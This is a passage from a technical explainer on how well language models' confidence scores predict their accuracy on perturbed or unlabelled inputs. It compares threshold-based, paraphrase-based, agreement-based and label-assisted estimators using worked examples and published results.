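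CaliDist needs one extra call per alternative option, or three for a question with four options and nine for one with ten. Its main tests use clean questions, so its effect on misspelled or dialect text is unknown. It could plausibly help, because typos mostly changed French answers where the top two options were close, and a hint should also change those answers most easily.

### Sampling across paraphrases

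Repeated samples of one prompt can't show how much the answer depends on its wording. Suppose a model has ten paraphrases of the planet question and always answers "Mercury" to seven of them and "Venus" to the other three. Sampling any single wording gives perfect agreement, including on the three where the answer is wrong. Sampling across all ten gives "Mercury" a confidence of 0.70. If w stands for a wording, this estimates

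P(a) = Σ_w P(w) · P(a | w)

instead of P(a | w) for the one wording the user happened to choose.

This average should contain useful information, since disagreement between rewordings tracked the difficulty of maths problems in the study by Bao and colleagues.

Using paraphrases doesn't guarantee good calibration, however. Jawad and Caragea compared CaliDist with SPUQ, a 2024 method that combines paraphrases with changes to the sampling temperature. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, SPUQ's ECE was 12.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.5 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 4.7 and 1.6 for CaliDist. Llama's uncorrected confidence had an ECE of 12.6 on the same test, so SPUQ didn't improve calibration there. CaliDist had the advantage of using labelled answers, as it did in the comparison with sampling agreement. Fitting a temperature or a histogram map to the paraphrase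 scores would make the comparison fairer.

Paraphrasing requires one model call per wording, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. If another model writes them, it will probably also correct typos, which combines sampling with input restoration. But if that model misreads the original question, every paraphrase will repeat the misreading, and the answers can agree with each other and still be wrong.

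## Can confidence predict accuracy on new inputs without labels?

The operator of a deployed model sees its confidence in every answer but usually can't tell which answers are correct. If accuracy and mean confidence have a known linear relationship, the operator can estimate accuracy from confidence. In the invented typo test, Model B had an accuracy of 0.80 and a mean confidence of 0.90 on clean text, and its accuracy fell by 3 points for each point of confidence lost. If its mean confidence on this week's inputs is 0.87, its accuracy should be about 0.80 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.71. But the relationship doesn't always hold for real models, and in some tests on language models, estimates from confidence were wrong by 15 points or more. Such estimates also can't detect a loss of accuracy that leaves confidence unchanged.

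### Three estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy on new inputs is the model's mean confidence on them. Its error is the mean gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) on those inputs, so it works only if that gap is small.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that mean confidence was too optimistic for image classifiers, and proposed using only the change in it. Their estimate, the difference of confidences, starts from the accuracy on a labelled set:

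Estimate = A_labelled + (C_new − C_labelled)

Constant overconfidence cancels out, so the model doesn't have to be calibrated, but the slope has to be 1.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident answers instead. Their method is called average thresholded confidence.

1. On the labelled set, find the threshold t for which the share of answers with confidence above t equals the accuracy.
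2. On the new inputs, use the share of answers above t as the estimate.

Here is an invented example with ten answers in each set.

| Set | Confidences | Mean | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, 7 correct | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.71, 0.62, 0.57 | 0.82 | 7 |
| New | 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70, 0.69, 0.64, 0.58, 0.53 | 0.76 | 5 |

Seven labelled answers are correct, so the threshold must lie between 0.71 and 0.79, for example at 0.75. Five new answers have confidence above it, so the estimated accuracy is 0.50. The estimate is 0.76 using mean confidence and 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64 using the difference of confidences.

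The thresholded estimate fell furthest because it depends only on how many answers cross the threshold. If 3 percent of a model's answers lie in each 0.01-wide band of confidence near the threshold, lowering every confidence by 0.01 lowers the estimate by 3 points. The method therefore implies a slope of about 3 between accuracy and confidence for that model, whatever the true slope is.

Coarse verbalized confidence can also prevent a threshold from selecting the required share of answers. If a model states 95 percent confidence for 60 percent of its answers and 90 percent confidence for another 30 percent, a threshold can select 60 or 90 percent of the answers, but not the 80 percent needed to match an accuracy of 0.80.

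*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) fits a separate threshold for each predicted class. This could help if a model is more overconfident when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no", and a perturbation changes how often it answers "yes".

### From image classifiers to language models

Garg and colleagues tested all three estimates on image classifiers and DistilBERT, a small language model. The table shows the average error in percentage points after temperature scaling on the original data.

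| New inputs | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence did best in every row, but its advantage didn't carry over to larger language models. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA and OPT models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*. Accuracy estimates from thresholded confidence were off by 20 to 38 points on average, compared with 5 to 13 for mean confidence. The researchers took the thresholds from other tasks, where the same confidence may correspond to a different accuracy.

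Even the 5 points are less impressive than they look. For three of the four models on MMLU, a model's average accuracy on other subjects predicted its accuracy on a given subject better than its mean confidence did. Those three models got only 27 to 31 percent of the four-option questions right, so their accuracy was close to chance and easy to predict.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five open models that turn questions into database queries. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 15.9 points using the difference of confidences and 17.7 using thresholded confidence, and both methods systematically overestimated accuracy. Estimating accuracy by checking seven randomly chosen answers by hand would give an average error of about 16 points at worst, when true accuracy is 50 percent.

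Thresholded confidence had errors of 17 to 18 points for every model from 2 to 70 billion parameters and for five image classifiers. Such uniformity is odd, and the test's design may affect the errors more than the choice of model does. Pham and colleagues also report similar errors for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they used a separate text encoder for these models, so the results don't test the models' own confidence.

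One paper's own method predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.7 points. It learns from other models how changes in the data affect accuracy. It needs no labels for the new inputs, but it uses other labelled data sets to adapt to the new model.

Mean confidence can be a poor guide to which conditions have higher accuracy, even though ranking them might seem easier than estimating the accuracy itself. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini's mean confidence to rank 15 US cities by how accurately classifiers recognised offensive tweets from them. The rank correlation with true accuracy was only 0.25, and it was 0.16 for product reviews in 15 categories. The accuracies seem to include those of other classifiers, so this isn't a clean test of whether a model's confidence predicts the accuracy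 of its own answers.

The true accuracies were also close together, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities and 1.5 across product categories. Light typos in the French questions changed accuracy by similarly small amounts, so ranking such conditions by confidence would probably be unreliable too.

### What the estimates would have predicted under perturbation

The difference of confidences can be calculated for several perturbation tests described earlier. All figures are percentages.

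| Model and perturbation | Accuracy before | Estimated accuracy after | True accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, French surface errors | 74.0 | 73.0 | 72.2 |
| VITA-1.5, one channel replaced | 87.1 | 82.1 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5, one channel replaced | 96.5 | 96.1 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, swapped letters in maths problems | 56.0 | 55.4 | 37.3 |

The estimate is close for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell only slightly and whose confidence fell by more than half that amount. For LLaDA, the estimate misses nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

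Measuring how much accuracy falls per point of confidence on labelled perturbed inputs can improve the estimate. When one channel was replaced, VITA-1.5 lost 9.8 points of accuracy and 5.0 points of confidence, a slope of 1.96. With two channels replaced, its confidence was 12.1 points below the original. Applying the slope gives a predicted accuracy of 63.4 percent, while assuming that accuracy fell by as many points as confidence gives 75.0 percent. The true accuracy was 56.6 percent, so the slope gave a closer estimate but still underestimated the loss, because accuracy fell more per point of confidence than it had with one channel replaced.

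A steep slope also magnifies noise in mean confidence. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.10, its mean over 500 inputs has a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. A slope of 3 turns that into an error of 1.3 points in estimated accuracy, while a slope of 22, like Gemini's with up to two channels replaced, turns it into an error of 10 points.

The difference of confidences can also predict accuracy less well than mean confidence does. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, mean confidence was 24.6 points higher than accuracy when guesses had to be within one year. The models were underconfident by 11.5 points on the easier 20-year questions, so a difference-of-confidences estimate based on those questions would have been 36.1 points too high.

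All three estimates miss a drop in accuracy if confidence doesn't respond to the perturbation. Suppose typos reduce the number of correct answers in the labelled example from seven to four, but the ten confidences stay the same. Mean confidence is still 0.82 and the other two estimates are still 0.70, although accuracy is now 0.40. A correction fitted on clean text can't fix this. Estimates for reasoning models that stay confident under typos could fail in this way. Xia and colleagues found that most confidence measures have low sensitivity, which raises a related concern.

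### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond confidence. Suppose an operator knows everything about the old inputs and their correct answers, and exactly how often each new input occurs. The operator still can't determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new inputs without an assumption that settles how those inputs relate to their correct answers. If two different sets of correct answers both fit what the operator knows, the same model outputs may be more accurate under one set than the other.

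In an invented example, a model labels reviews with mild wording as positive and those with harsh wording as negative. It is right on 75 of these 100 labelled reviews:

| | Mild wording | Harsh wording |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45 | 5 |
| Negative | 20 | 30 |

The operator then receives 100 unlabelled reviews, 80 mild and 20 harsh. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **The mix of wordings changed, but each wording means what it did before.** About 69 percent of mild reviews are still positive and 86 percent of harsh ones negative, so accuracy is 0.80 × 0.692 + 0.20 × 0.857 = 0.725. This is covariate shift.
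- **More customers are satisfied, but satisfied and dissatisfied customers write as before.** The new mix then implies 80 positive reviews, of which 72 are mild, and 20 negative ones, of which 12 are harsh. The model is right on 84. This is called label shift.

The same unlabelled reviews are compatible with accuracy falling from 75 to 72.5 percent or rising to 84 percent, so no method can estimate accuracy correctly in both cases without labels for these reviews.

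If the operator knows that the new inputs contain typos, they can add typos to labelled questions and measure accuracy directly. This assumes that the artificial typos affect the model in the same way as users' typos. Garg and colleagues show how such an assumption can fail with images of animals. They fitted a line between confidence and accuracy on distorted or newly collected images of familiar kinds of animal, then applied it to unfamiliar kinds. The line reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without such fitting.

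### Agreement between models

Agreement between models is a second signal that needs no labels. If two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so more disagreement can mean lower accuracy. But the rate of agreement is not an estimate of accuracy. Two models that are each right 80 percent of the time can agree on anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of questions, depending on how many errors they share.

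Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks that classify images. They plotted each model's accuracy on new images against its accuracy on the original ones, and did the same for the agreement between pairs of models. When the accuracies lay on a straight line, the agreements lay on almost the same line. The line is straight after a transformation called the probit, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

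Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + intercept

An operator can fit the slope and intercept to the agreements, then apply them to a model's known accuracy on the original data. On one set of new images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 95 percent accuracy on the original images, that line predicts 88.6 percent accuracy on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 87.9 percent.

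An operator can partly check the method's estimate by testing whether agreement follows a line. On a set of cancer-tissue images, neither agreement (R² = 0.23) nor accuracy followed a line, so an operator would know not to trust the estimate. Where agreement did follow a line, the average error was at most 2 points.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the test to language models fine-tuned on each task, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The errors are averages, given as a percentage of the true score.

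| New inputs | Agreement line | Raw agreement | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.6 | 26.6 | 30.9 | 9.2 | 19.1 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 26.5 | 34.9 | 7.3 | 24.4 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 6.3 |

The agreement line did far better on the two question-answering tests, but it works only if the models' errors differ enough. Copies of one model trained on the same examples in a different order agreed too often, while starting each copy with a different random final layer worked. The method was also unreliable for models used without task-specific training, which is now a common way to use language models.

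Simpler consistency measures have mixed results. In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025), a consistency measure correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4o mini's accuracy, though the p-value implies only about ten data points. The most consistent model was also the most accurate in just 60 percent of cases. *Operadic consistency* (2026) fitted a line relating consistency to accuracy across eleven models, and used it to predict a twelfth model's accuracy on the same data set to within 3 points on average. That line describes different models on the same questions, so it may not hold for one model as its inputs change.

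Agreement among repeated samples from a single model can also improve the estimate from mean confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses this agreement instead of labels to calibrate a model. When the language of the questions changed, the method's average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. ECE is at least as large as the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so the method's mean confidence differed from accuracy by at most 8 percentage points on average. But agreement, like confidence, overestimates accuracy when a misspelling leads every sample, or every model, to the same wrong answer.

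### Checking an estimate with a few labels

Operators can detect such failures by labelling a small random sample of the new inputs. Suppose the accuracy estimated from confidence or agreement is 0.78, but only 60 of 100 sampled answers are correct. The 95 percent margin of error on the sample's accuracy is about ±10 percentage points, so the estimate is almost certainly too high. A sample of 100 is too small, however, to distinguish an accuracy of 0.78 from one of 0.72.

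The operator can also use the labels to correct the estimate. *PRECISE* (2026) describes a general method for this, prediction-powered inference. Applied to confidence, it adds the average error in the labelled sample to the mean confidence over all the new inputs:

Estimate = C_all + average of (a_i − c_i) over the labelled answers

If mean confidence is 0.85 over 10,000 answers, and the 100 labelled ones have a mean confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.74, the estimated accuracy over all 10,000 is 0.85 − (0.86 − 0.74) = 0.73. This estimate is right on average even if the model is badly calibrated.

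Whether it is more precise than the labelled accuracy alone depends on how confidence relates to correctness. With many unlabelled answers, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

var(a − c) = var(a) + var(c) − 2·cov(a, c)

This is smaller than var(a) only if the slope of correctness on confidence over single answers, cov(a, c)/var(c), is above one half. Of the six models in Lee's handwriting test, only Claude Fable 5 met that condition, with a slope of 0.6.

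Even perfectly calibrated confidence may save few labels in estimating accuracy, because using it reduces the variance of the estimate by a share of only r², where r is the correlation between confidence and correctness. If confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, r is 0.33, so 100 labels combined with confidence scores give about the same precision as 112 labels alone.

Small groups need their own labelled samples. If a tenth of users write in a dialect, a random sample of 100 answers will include about ten of theirs. At an accuracy of 0.70, the 95% margin of error for those ten is about ±28 points, which could hide a serious loss of accuracy.
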